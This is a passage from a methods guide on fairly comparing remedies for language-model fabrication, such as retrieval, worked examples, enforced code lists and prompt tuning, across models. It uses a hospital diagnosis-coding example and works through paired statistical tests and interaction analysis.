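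To test whether differences in knowledge explain why retrieval helps one model more than another, researchers can ask each model every question several times without supplied text. They can then report retrieval's effect separately for questions the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. Recording whether each retrieved passage contained the answer, as Mallen and colleagues did, also helps. If retrieval's effect differs between two models only on questions that one of them usually answers correctly without supplied text, knowledge is the likely reason.

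### Coping with a longer prompt

Retrieval and worked examples both lengthen the prompt, and some models handle this better than others. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared six models on 1,294 factual questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. It also tested two of the models with four similar documents alongside the correct one.

| Documents in the prompt | Claude Opus | GPT-4o |
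| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.3% correct | 46.7% correct |
| The correct one | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| The correct one and four others | 84.3% | 92.2% |

The two models knew about equally much and were equally good at using a single document, but the extra documents cost Claude Opus almost ten points and GPT-4o only two. Many of Claude's additional errors matched neither the correct document nor its original answer from memory. It may have taken values from the other documents. (This is the Claude Opus of early 2024, and its successors may behave differently.)

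A long prompt can also make a model break the required format. Even without retrieval, ClinicalCamel filled in all the required fields only about a fifth of the time. It came without a chat template, the set of markers that separates instructions from answers, so Challa and colleagues had to add a Llama-style one. A model that struggles this much with the format has little capacity left for the two research abstracts that retrieval adds.

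Replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant text of the same length will show whether length is the problem. If the irrelevant text hurts performance as much, the content of the passages isn't the cause. Format errors and wrong answers should go in separate columns, because a better parser can fix only the format errors.

### Worked examples and stronger models

The problem of format also helps explain why worked examples have become less useful for stronger models. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on about 1,300 school mathematics problems. One of them, Mathstral, specialises in mathematical reasoning. The examples used either human-written solutions from the dataset or the model's own earlier correct solutions. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of prompt, using between one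 and 16 examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples written by people | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own examples | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |

Examples written by people cost Mathstral about ten points and gained Llama 13. Mathstral's own solutions cost it almost nothing, so the harm probably came from having to imitate an unfamiliar style, not from the longer prompt. Llama's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the single phrase "Let's think step by step" did slightly better than any number of examples written by people. Qwen lost only one point. (The paper's text reports a larger loss for Qwen, but its detailed results include the 87.6%.)

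Some of the apparent effects of examples came only from formatting. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number. The first scoring method alone would have made Qwen look barely able to do arithmetic.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault in widely used testing software, which took the last number in an output as the answer even when the model had clearly marked a different one. After they corrected this, strong models did about as well or better without examples. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited from them. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" rarely made the stronger models worse, which suggests that they mostly made little use of the examples' content.

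Both studies measured mathematical reasoning, not fabrication, and used models from 2023 and 2024. A model that ignores the reasoning in an example may still learn from it that it can decline to answer. In the radiology test by Sinha and McDonald, an example of declining affected nearly every model, including recent ones. Researchers could find out which part of an example affects fabrication in a given model by scrambling the content of the examples but keeping their format, as Cheng and colleagues did.

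### Following the text or following memory

When a supplied document contradicts what a model remembers, some models usually follow the document and others often keep their own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou measured this by changing the answers in the documents. The first two columns below cover cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

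| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its right answer | Followed the right document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents equally well, but GPT-4o was nearly twice as likely to adopt the answer from a wrong one (58.5% versus 32.7%). A test that used only correct documents would not show this difference. In a real collection, the effect depends on how many documents are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, and each model could answer half of the affected questions correctly without them, Claude's advantage would be 0.1 × 0.5 × (58.5 − 32.7), or about 1.3 points of overall accuracy.

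The models were less likely to follow a document if its answer was far from their own, or if they had assigned their own answer a high probability. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose true limit was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. GPT-4 also followed documents less often when the prompt told it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text.

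The package study by Djire and colleagues shows how this can affect a comparison of remedies. According to its abstract, retrieval lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, the count given earlier, but the detailed results show a fall in 24. Seven of the eight increases were in JavaScript, where the package index or the search was evidently faulty. In each cell below, the rate without retrieval comes first.

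| Language | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 24.1% / 7.9% | 24.5% / 18.9% |
| Ruby | 53.9% / 3.5% | 35.5% / 22.7% |
| Rust | 39.9% / 2.9% | 37.8% / 28.7% |
| JavaScript | 33.7% / 60.9% | 24.5% / 28.6% |

In Python and Rust, the two models started at almost the same level, so room for improvement can't explain why Gemma gained so much more. The simplest explanation is that Gemma largely copied the search results, whether that helped or hurt, while Llama kept relying on memory. The study didn't check how many of the names came from the search results, which would have settled the question.

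The same conflict arises with structured knowledge. For the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro changed the answers in knowledge graphs and then asked questions about them. The replacements ranged from similar names to comical ones to meaningless strings of characters. Dell'Oro tested several methods, including Luo and colleagues' graph-constrained reasoning, which allows only paths that exist in the graph. The final answer is unconstrained, and for that step Dell'Oro compared two sizes of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano and the full GPT-4.1.

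| Change to the graph | GPT-4.1 nano followed the graph | GPT-4.1 followed the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 88% |
| Slight | 64% | 60% |
| Significant | 52% | 57% |
| Comical | 63% | 62% |
| Meaningless string | 24% | 41% |

Forcing the paths to exist in the graph clearly doesn't make the final answer agree with them. In most of the failures, the prompt contained at least one correct path. GPT-4.1, the larger model, was no more faithful to the graph than nano except when the answer was a meaningless string. In that case, the 95% intervals are 22–26% for nano and 30–51% for GPT-4.1. The second interval is wide because Dell'Oro ran GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions, compared with 1,462 for nano.

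The choice of method may also depend on the model. On unaltered graphs, nano did better with graph-constrained reasoning than with a related method called Reasoning on Graphs (87% against 80%), while GPT-4.1 did slightly better with Reasoning on Graphs (91% against 88%). With 86 questions, GPT-4.1's preference could easily be due to chance. (The thesis also compares its results with a *ClashEval* figure of 31.3% for GPT-4o, but that figure belongs to Claude Opus.)

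A hospital could run the same kind of test by swapping the descriptions of C78.31 and C78.32 in the supplied code list and counting how many answers follow the altered list. A high share is reassuring if the list is reliable, because the model will use new codes that conflict with its training. But the model will also repeat any mistake in the list.

### How readily the model declines

When retrieval fails to find the answer, some models decline to answer and others guess. In the earlier example, where both models used the same retriever, this difference alone accounted for the gap between overall fabrication rates of 6% and 14%. Roig's tests showed that a model's accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to whether it will decline or guess.

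Retrieval can also change how willing a model is to decline a question. In tests by Joren and colleagues, this effect was far larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without retrieval, Gemini declined every question and so gave no wrong answers. Any wrong answer it gave with retrieval was therefore an increase, even if the search worked well.

Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named more distinct packages also invented a larger share of them, while the models with the lowest rates kept to a smaller set of well-known packages. For package names, this correlation is the closest evidence on whether declining to answer reduces fabrication, but naming fewer packages isn't the same as declining. The cautious models were also better at writing code, so caution may not be the reason for their low rates. The oncology study offers no evidence on this point because its prompt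 required a complete record every time.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of declining by running each model with and without retrieval under two instructions, one that requires an answer and one that permits "I don't know". The test also needs some questions that the documents can't answer. If two models fabricate at similar rates when they have to answer, but at different rates when they may decline, the difference comes from how readily they decline. A developer may then be able to narrow the gap with a clearer instruction, which takes much less work than replacing the model or rebuilding the search.

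## Designing a fair comparison across models

In a fair comparison of remedies, every model answers every question under every condition, or arm, such as "retrieval" or "no grounding". Suppose a hospital has to choose one of four models for its coding system, and also has to choose among retrieval, worked examples and a validator. It would write the questions first, then define the arms, decide whether they should all contain the same information, tune the prompts, fix the settings, and run and grade everything. It should also choose its main fabrication rate, including the denominator, before anyone sees a result.

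### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Example | Right answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known from memory | The code for ordinary high blood pressure | I10 | Whether a remedy spoils answers the model already had |
| Answerable only from the collection | Who approves a changed code, according to the hospital's own manual | The person named in the manual | Whether a remedy supplies missing facts |
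| Unanswerable | The diagnosis code for a note that records only an appointment | "No code" | Whether the model declines |
| Fictional, or later than every model's training data | The code for a made-up disease, or the new code for cancer that has spread to the larynx | "No code", or C78.31 | What the model does when memory can't help |

Whether a question is of the first or second kind depends on the model, since a newer one may have learned facts in training that an older one has to retrieve. The repeated test without supplied text, described earlier, will sort these questions for each model. The last kind avoids this problem as long as web search is off and nobody has published the made-up questions.

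Each unanswerable question also needs an answerable counterpart, or a model that declines everything will look perfect. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, built a benchmark of code fabrication this way. It has 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy, such as one to use "serde_ultra", a Rust package that doesn't exist. Another 91 requests change as little as possible in these to make the task possible, for instance by naming a real package. Across 17 open-weight models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests contained fabrication and 31% were refusals. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 possible requests, so excessive caution doesn't explain the refusals.

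A comparison should report results separately for each kind of request, because models can improve on one kind and not another. On requests that contradict a theorem or themselves, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On requests with plausible names for things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, complied with all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Testing only the first kind of request would have made it look as if larger models were solving the problem.

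The same study shows why every model and arm needs the same questions. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. If the retrieval arm got easier questions than the examples arm, the difference in difficulty could easily outweigh the effect of the remedy.

With 400 questions, four models, nine arms, three wordings and two runs of each, the hospital would need 86,400 answers. If that costs too much, it should drop the second run before cutting any questions.

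### The arms and what each one isolates

| Arm | What the model gets | Compare with | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No grounding | The question and the answer format | | The starting rate |
| 2. Permission to decline | Arm 1 plus "write 'no code' if you are unsure" | 1 | The instruction |
| 3. Irrelevant text | Arm 2 plus unrelated passages as long as the retrieved ones | 2 | Extra length |
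| 4. Worked examples | Arm 2 plus solved cases | 2 | The examples |
| 5. Real retrieval | Arm 2 plus whatever the search finds | 3 | The content of the passages |
| 6. Guaranteed passage | Arm 5, with the right passage swapped in if the search missed it | 5 | Search failures |
| 7. Structured knowledge as text | Arm 2 plus part of the code list | 3 | The content of the list |
| 8. Structured knowledge enforced | Arm 7, with software that blocks or rejects unlisted codes | 7 | Enforcement |
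| 9. A combination | For example, retrieval and worked examples | 4 and 5 | What each adds to the other |

Every arm from the second onwards includes permission to decline. If only the retrieval arm included it, retrieval would get credit for the instruction's effect. That effect could be large. In the genome study by Ali and colleagues, replacing a prompt that required a number in every field removed nearly all the fabrication.

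Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, retracted a result because the prompts being compared gave different instructions. The study gave six models 125 questions, with or without facts from a knowledge graph. At first, the prompt with facts told the models to use only those facts, while the prompt without facts let them use their own knowledge. The graph appeared to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps. When both prompts told the models to use only supplied facts, the graph helped on questions of up to three steps, and the four-step result was inconclusive.

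The average scores show how much depends on the baseline. They measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | "Use only the provided facts" | Own knowledge allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Unrelated to the question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

Correct facts raise the score by 0.54 in the first column, which uses the strict instruction, and by 0.33 in the second. The first gain is larger because a model that obeys the strict instruction has to decline when it has no facts, and declining scores zero. Mixing the columns, as the retracted comparison did, gives a gain of only 0.28. It is safest to test both instructions with and without the facts and compare results within a column.

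The last row matters too. Results with unrelated facts are 0.396 worse than with correct ones (0.627 − 0.231), but most of that gap comes from losing the correct facts. They are only 0.068 worse than with no facts at all.

The two prompts in the top row can't be compared reliably because only the strict one required a fixed answer format. Changing the scoring program's fallback rule reversed which prompt scored higher. Every arm should therefore use the same answer format, even if the rest of the prompt differs.

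#### Irrelevant text

Studies disagree about whether prompt length alone harms performance, so its effect is worth measuring. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small models did worse as blank space lengthened the prompt, even though the evidence they needed was still there. But in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), irrelevant filler raised the average length of each item from 136 to 326 tokens and made little difference to performance.

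The filler needs to be chosen carefully, because models may copy from it. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested models that read several proposed solutions to a problem before answering. Solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the accuracy loss that relevant solutions caused, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the unrelated text. For the hospital, filler without diagnosis codes would be a cleaner control for length than passages full of other codes, which the model might copy.

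Each filler passage should also be the same length as the real passages. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced passages that resembled the right one with unrelated passages of equal length. This raised a Qwen model's exact-match score by 4.5 points when passages had 50 words, but did not raise it when they had 80.

#### Guaranteed passages, enforcement and combinations

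In the guaranteed-passage arm, the right passage should replace one of the search results, so that the number of passages stays the same. Canedo's results suggest that it matters little which one it replaces. Each prompt there contained 50 facts, always including those needed for the answer, and replacing about half of the 50 with unrelated facts changed the average score by just 0.003. Unanswerable questions have no right passage, so their prompts stay as they are.

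Pillai's study of business questions did not include the comparison between arms 7 and 8, since only the system with the validator received all the rules or could retry. Arm 7 should get as many attempts as arm 8. Otherwise, part of arm 8's gain may come from the extra attempts.

A useful way to test retries is to start each arm from the same failures. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the same model repair each of 113 failed programs in two ways, with up to five attempts. It repaired 67 when given only the error messages and 88 when a planning step could also look up related parts of the software. Both arms began with identical code, so luck in the first draft can't explain the difference.

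Their main experiment is harder to interpret. Adding a graph of the software and worked examples together raised the share of programs that ran on the first try from 58.5% to 76.0%, but no arm had only one of them, so their effects can't be separated. The test tasks and the examples also came from tutorials for the same software, so some examples may have been close to the answer.

The hospital also needs to test each remedy alone to learn what combining them adds. Suppose the fabrication rate is 20% with neither remedy, 15% with examples, 6% with retrieval and 5% with both. Examples then remove five percentage points on their own but only one when added to retrieval, which may not justify the longer prompt.

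### Giving every arm the same information

The comparison is hard mainly because retrieval supplies facts and ordinary worked examples don't. If retrieval finds the line for C78.31 and the examples show only the pharynx and the oral cavity, retrieval will do better on the larynx question. That result shows that having the answer helps, but it isn't evidence that passages guide a model better than examples do.

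To compare the methods themselves, the hospital can prepare one set of facts for each question and present it in several forms. For the larynx question, the set might contain the codes C78.31, C78.32 and C79.83 with their meanings.

| Form | How the packet appears |
| --- | --- |
| Passage | "C78.31 is the code for cancer that has spread to the larynx", and similar sentences for the other two |
| Worked examples | Three short notes, each about one of the sites, with its code |
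| Structured text | Code: C78.31. Type: secondary cancer. Site: larynx. The same fields for the other two |
| Enforced list | The structured text, plus software that permits only the three codes or "no code" |

The enforced version still includes the text because a bare list of permitted codes would hold less information than the other forms, and the model would have to rely on its training for what each code means. The packets for unanswerable questions should contain related codes but no right answer, so that the presence of a packet doesn't indicate that an answer exists.

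Canedo compared seven ways of writing the same facts, from ordinary sentences to formal database notation. The average scores of the best and worst formats differed by 0.234 on one-step questions and by 0.036 on three-step questions. The one-step questions came from a different benchmark, so the number of steps may not explain why these gaps differed. Some formats also replaced readable names with identifiers, which can make the same facts harder to read.

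A simpler option is to put the right passage in the prompt and test the model with and without ordinary few-shot examples. This shows whether the examples help the model use facts it has been given, which is what they are meant to do in most real systems.

If the hospital only needs to decide which system to install, it shouldn't equalise the information they use. Retrieval is useful because it gives a model access to a large, current collection, and nobody can write worked examples for 74,000 codes. The hospital should compare complete systems, with their actual search and errors and similar setup budgets. The result will apply to those systems and that collection, but it won't do much to explain why one of them did better.

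This practical comparison should also include cost, preferably as the total spent divided by the number of successes. In one of the two set-ups Sun and colleagues tested, the added knowledge raised token use by 65.9%, but the cost of each successful program rose by only 1.3%, because more programs succeeded and fewer needed repairs. For medical codes, the hospital would also want to count the cost of finding and correcting false ones.

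### One prompt for all models, or one for each?

Evaluators disagree about whether every model should get the same prompt. A shared prompt rules out differences in prompting as an explanation for a difference between models, and it prevents a team from putting extra work into the prompt for its favourite. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into vectors, found that giving one model its best prompt and the rest their default prompts was enough to change the rankings.

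Prompts may also matter less than people fear. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tried three prompts, from generic to specific, on 15 models. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by 0.034, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242. Mid-ranked models often swapped places, but the strong and weak groups remained separate. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring programs that reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

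The case for tuning is that a shared prompt may suit one model and handicap another, and that a company will adjust the prompt for whichever model it buys. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used software to improve the instructions for each of five models on eight sets of tasks. They measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

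The rank correlation is 1 if the ranking stays the same and averages 0 if the new order is random. The mean was 0.23, which means that about six of the ten pairs kept their order, compared with five expected by chance.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found that the gain from a prompting method also depends on the model. With the best of five methods, o3 Mini gained 2.3 points on average and the much smaller Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. The ranking of the six models changed on five of seven benchmarks. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six prompt optimisers on eight models and found that the best optimiser varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ranked below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 before optimisation and above both afterwards.

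Some of this reshuffling is surely noise. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the tuning to see whether it would give the same prompts. On one of the benchmarks used by Aali and colleagues, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% before tuning and trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% after. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Tuning can also lower scores. One optimiser cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same benchmark from 64.7% to 56.5%. All these studies measured how well models did their tasks, so they don't show how much tuning changes fabrication.

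A shared prompt tests how models respond to the same instructions, while tuned prompts test what each model can do once its prompt has been improved. The hospital could report both results. If retrieval beats few-shot examples with the shared prompt but not after tuning, the original few-shot prompt was probably poor. If retrieval does better in both tests, the evidence that it works better is much stronger.

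Every combination of model and arm must get the same amount of prompt tuning. Comparing a carefully tuned retrieval prompt with a first-draft examples prompt is as unfair as tuning only one model. The hospital might allow 20 candidate prompts for each combination and test each on the same 100 questions. For four models and nine arms, that means 72,000 more answers, so it may want to tune only the arms it might install. Optimisers that need a lot of computation may not be necessary. In tests by Aali and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two optimisers they tested averaged only 66.3% between them.

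The score used to tune prompts should penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Otherwise, tuning may favour prompts that discourage models from answering "no code".

Tuning and final testing need separate questions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the remaining material for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A fabrication study should probably keep more for the final test, because measuring rare errors takes many questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that the winning prompt can change with the random seed and the questions used to choose it. It proposes choosing the prompt whose score has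 the highest lower confidence limit, which favours prompts that reliably do well over those that scored well by chance.

### Why one wording is not enough

Even with fixed instructions, a user's phrasing can change the result. Dasu and colleagues put their impossible requests into ten everyday framings. The fabrication rate was 64% for "For our internal docs, write a short example", against 44% for "Quick question, how do I…?" and 43% for "I'm learning…". The gap between the first framing and the two questions was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Models seem more likely to object when a user asks a question than when the request sounds like approved, routine work.

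Each request appeared in only one framing, so differences in difficulty between requests may account for part of the gap. Adjusting for the type of request didn't change the ranking of the framings, but it can't remove every difference between individual requests. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing every request in every framing. It might use an instruction ("Code this note for the record"), a question ("Which code fits this note?") and a bare command ("Code:").

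A gap of 21 points is larger than the effect of many remedies, so a comparison that uses only one wording may reach a conclusion that depends on that wording. A fair comparison should mainly check whether one remedy's advantage over another changes with the wording. If the first wording raises all the rates by ten points, retrieval's lead over examples is unaffected, but if the lead disappears, the hospital needs to know which wording its own software will use.

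### Settings to fix or report

The exact model version and the company that hosts it matter. NAAIMES warns that providers may run the same model with different context limits or with its weights stored at lower precision, which can change its abilities. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, the 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters used compressed 4-bit weights, while the five larger ones ran at full precision. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from precision. One model's provider has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat the tests of that model through the same service.

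Sampling settings should match where possible. Dasu and colleagues ran 16 models at temperature 0, but ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 1.0 because it never finished its reasoning at 0. They disclosed this exception, and it was sensible. Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature 0, because the provider's handling of requests can introduce small differences between answers.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, since one company's "medium" may involve far more work than another's. Reporting the setting, the tokens used and the cost lets readers judge the difference. The output limit can also affect results. MiniMax-M3 used all 16,384 permitted tokens on 28 of 361 requests without giving an answer, but finished 23 of those 28 when the limit was 131,072. Counting the blank answers as fabrications raised its fabrication rate by about five points, so blank answers should be reported in a separate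 column.

Differences between models' results can come from features the provider has added, rather than from the models themselves. In the oncology study, for example, an OpenAI feature forced GPT-4o to return valid JSON, which is already a structured constraint. A fair comparison switches such a feature on for every model, switches it off for every model, or tests it as a separate arm. The same applies to built-in search and automatic retries. In one set-up used by Sun and colleagues, the model without added knowledge could take up to 12 turns, while the one with it had a single turn and no tools. This difference probably put their own method at a disadvantage, but it still makes the gain harder to interpret.

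Each model should receive the same passages, even though models divide text into tokens differently. The software should record whenever a context limit cuts a prompt short. If a model's limit is too small for an arm, that model needs a shorter version of the arm, and the other models should run the shorter version too.

All answers have to be graded the same way. NAAIMES allows prompts to vary with the purpose of a test but says the scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. A program can check codes against the list without any record of which arm produced them. For free text, the hospital should shuffle the answers and remove model names and phrases such as "according to passage 3", which would reveal the retrieval arm.

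Other information in the judge's prompt can also bias it. Dasu and colleagues gave their judge model a note explaining why each request was impossible. The judge often labeled blank answers as refusals, apparently because of the note, so the team had to add a separate rule. On a sample of 138 responses, the judge agreed with a person about the outcome 94% of the time, but about the type of fabrication only 67% of the time.

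Finally, the hospital should keep the full prompts, outputs and grades. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft American guide to this sort of testing in January 2026. That guide and the NAAIMES guide are both voluntary, so a published comparison may follow neither, and readers have to check.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did every model answer the same questions in every arm? If the study dropped failed or blank answers, how many came from each arm?
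- Were some questions unanswerable, with similar answerable ones to catch needless refusals?
- Could the models have known the answers already? Look for results without any supplied text, or for fictional or very recent facts.
- Did every arm have the same permission to decline and the same answer format?
- Did the examples contain the facts that retrieval supplied? If not, the study compared information as well as method.
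- Did retrieval find the right passage, and how did the models do when it was guaranteed?
- Was there an arm with the same rules as text but without enforcement or extra attempts?
- Who tuned the prompts, for how long, and on which questions? Be wary if only the new method received any tuning.
- Does the result hold for more than one wording?
- Do the model versions, reasoning settings, output limits and provider features appear in the paper, and do they match across models?
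- Did the graders know which method or model had produced each answer, and did anyone check a model judge against people?
- Does the paper report fabrications, right answers, refusals and cost together?

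## Analysing the results, with a worked example

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice to two models, A and B, and has tested both on the same 200 questions with and without retrieval. The numbers in this example are invented. Both models can answer "no code" with or without retrieval. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every wrong answer is a fabrication.

| Result | A, no retrieval | A, retrieval | B, no retrieval | B, retrieval |
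| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 110 | 70 | 160 | 166 |
| Fabricated | 80 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Declined | 10 | 110 | 20 | 30 |

### Points, percentages and odds

The fabrication rate per question fell from 40% to 10% for A and from 10% to 2% for B. There are three common ways to express the size of each drop. The odds in the last row are the number of questions with a fabrication divided by the number without one.

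| Scale | Calculation for A | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in percentage points | 40 − 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Relative reduction | 30 / 40 | 75% | 80% |
| Odds ratio | (20 / 180) / (80 / 120) | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In percentage points, retrieval helped A almost four times as much as B. In relative terms it helped B slightly more, and the odds ratios are nearly equal. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the effect appears to depend on the model, and the same counts could support either conclusion in a paper that reports only one scale.

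In real data, models' gains can also differ much more in percentage points than as a share of the errors they had left to remove. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Delaying the final answer raised their accuracy by 3.3, 3.1 and 14.4 points, which were 24.8%, 24.8% and 32.2% of their remaining errors.

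Percentage points are best for deciding whether a remedy is worth its cost. For every 1,000 questions, retrieval would prevent 300 fabrications with A and 80 with B, so the same search system would be a better investment with A. That doesn't make A the better model, because B fabricates as rarely without retrieval as A does with it.

The relative reduction is more useful for predicting the effect at a different starting rate. If A fabricated on only 20% of the hospital's everyday notes, a 75% reduction would leave 5%, whereas subtracting 30 points would give an impossible −10%. The relative reduction may also vary with the starting rate, but it can't produce a negative rate. The relative change also depends on which outcome one counts. The share of questions *without* a fabrication rose by 50% for A (from 60% to 90%) and by only 9% for B (from 90% to 98%).

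Odds ratios avoid that problem, since counting the opposite outcome inverts them, to 6.0 and 5.4. They also suit statistical models that adjust for several factors at once. But they are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 0.17 means that the odds of fabrication fell by 83%, not that the fabrication rate did.

### Comparing the same questions

Because A answered the same questions in both arms, the hospital can compare its results question by question.

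| Model A | Fabricated with retrieval | Not fabricated with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated without retrieval | 15 | 65 |
| Not fabricated without retrieval | 5 | 115 |

The 130 questions with the same result in both arms give no evidence about which arm is better. If retrieval made no difference, the other 70 should split about evenly, but they split 65 to 5. McNemar's test measures how unlikely that is. With b = 65 and c = 5,

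(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 70 = 51.4

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so 51.4 is very strong evidence of a difference. Some studies, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract one from the gap before squaring it, which would give 49.7 here. When the two arms disagree on only a few questions, an exact version of the test is safer. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses the exact version and warns that a significant result can depend on a handful of questions. With five disagreements or fewer, the exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if they all favour the same arm.

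The test doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the hospital also needs a 95% interval for the reduction. With n = 200 questions, it is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.30 ± 0.07

or about 23 to 37 percentage points. Treating the two arms as if they had used different questions would give 22 to 38. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired method because it removes the differences in difficulty that affect both sets of results. The gain in precision is modest here because retrieval changed so many answers. It would probably be larger in a comparison of two similar prompts.

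Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of questions in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the 5% level,

n = 7.85 · v / δ²

where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. Suppose the hospital expects retrieval and worked examples to differ by five points and to disagree on 15% of questions. Then v = 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and it needs about 460 questions. Its 200 would be plenty for the effect of retrieval on A but too few for this comparison.

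### Testing whether the effect differs between models

Suppose B fabricated on 17 questions only without retrieval, on one only with it, and on three both ways. Its reduction of eight points has an interval of about 4 to 12, so retrieval clearly helped both models. The interaction is the difference between the two reductions, 30 − 8 = 22 points. To find its interval, the hospital can resample the questions:

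1. Keep the four results for each question together (A and B, with and without retrieval).
2. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate both models' reductions from that draw and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole questions matters because a hard question can affect all four results. If retrieval prevented both models from fabricating on 12 questions, and changed at most one model's result on any other question, the interval would be about 15 to 29 points. This interval excludes zero, so the reductions in percentage points differ.

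The same procedure gives a different result on the relative scale. B's relative reduction is five points larger than A's, with an interval of roughly −15 to 25, so there is no good evidence of a difference. The choice of software can set the scale without anyone noticing. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests interactions using odds ratios. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a version of it to test whether the effect of web search depended on how people accessed a model. On the hospital's data, this method would find almost no interaction, even though the effects differ by 22 points. The hospital should choose the scale before it sees the results.

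A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another don't establish an interaction, though people often claim one on that basis. Suppose retrieval lowers one model's rate by 10 points, with an interval of 2 to 18, and another's by 6 points, with an interval of −2 to 14. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points, and if the two estimates are independent, its interval is about −7 to 15. The second model may have benefited just as much as the first. Comparing significance in this way can also miss a real interaction, as it would in the worked example, where both A and B improved significantly.

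Yeom and colleagues found a clear effect in one condition and an unclear one in another, and they tested the difference directly. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered accuracy by 2.6 points (0.8 to 4.4) under normal generation. It raised accuracy by 0.7 points (−0.9 to 2.3) under a rule that made the model write roughly from left to right. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was 3.3 points, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 5.1. It had been 7.7 points on the first 247 questions, before they tested 1,069 others. That drop is a good reason to confirm a surprising interaction on new questions.

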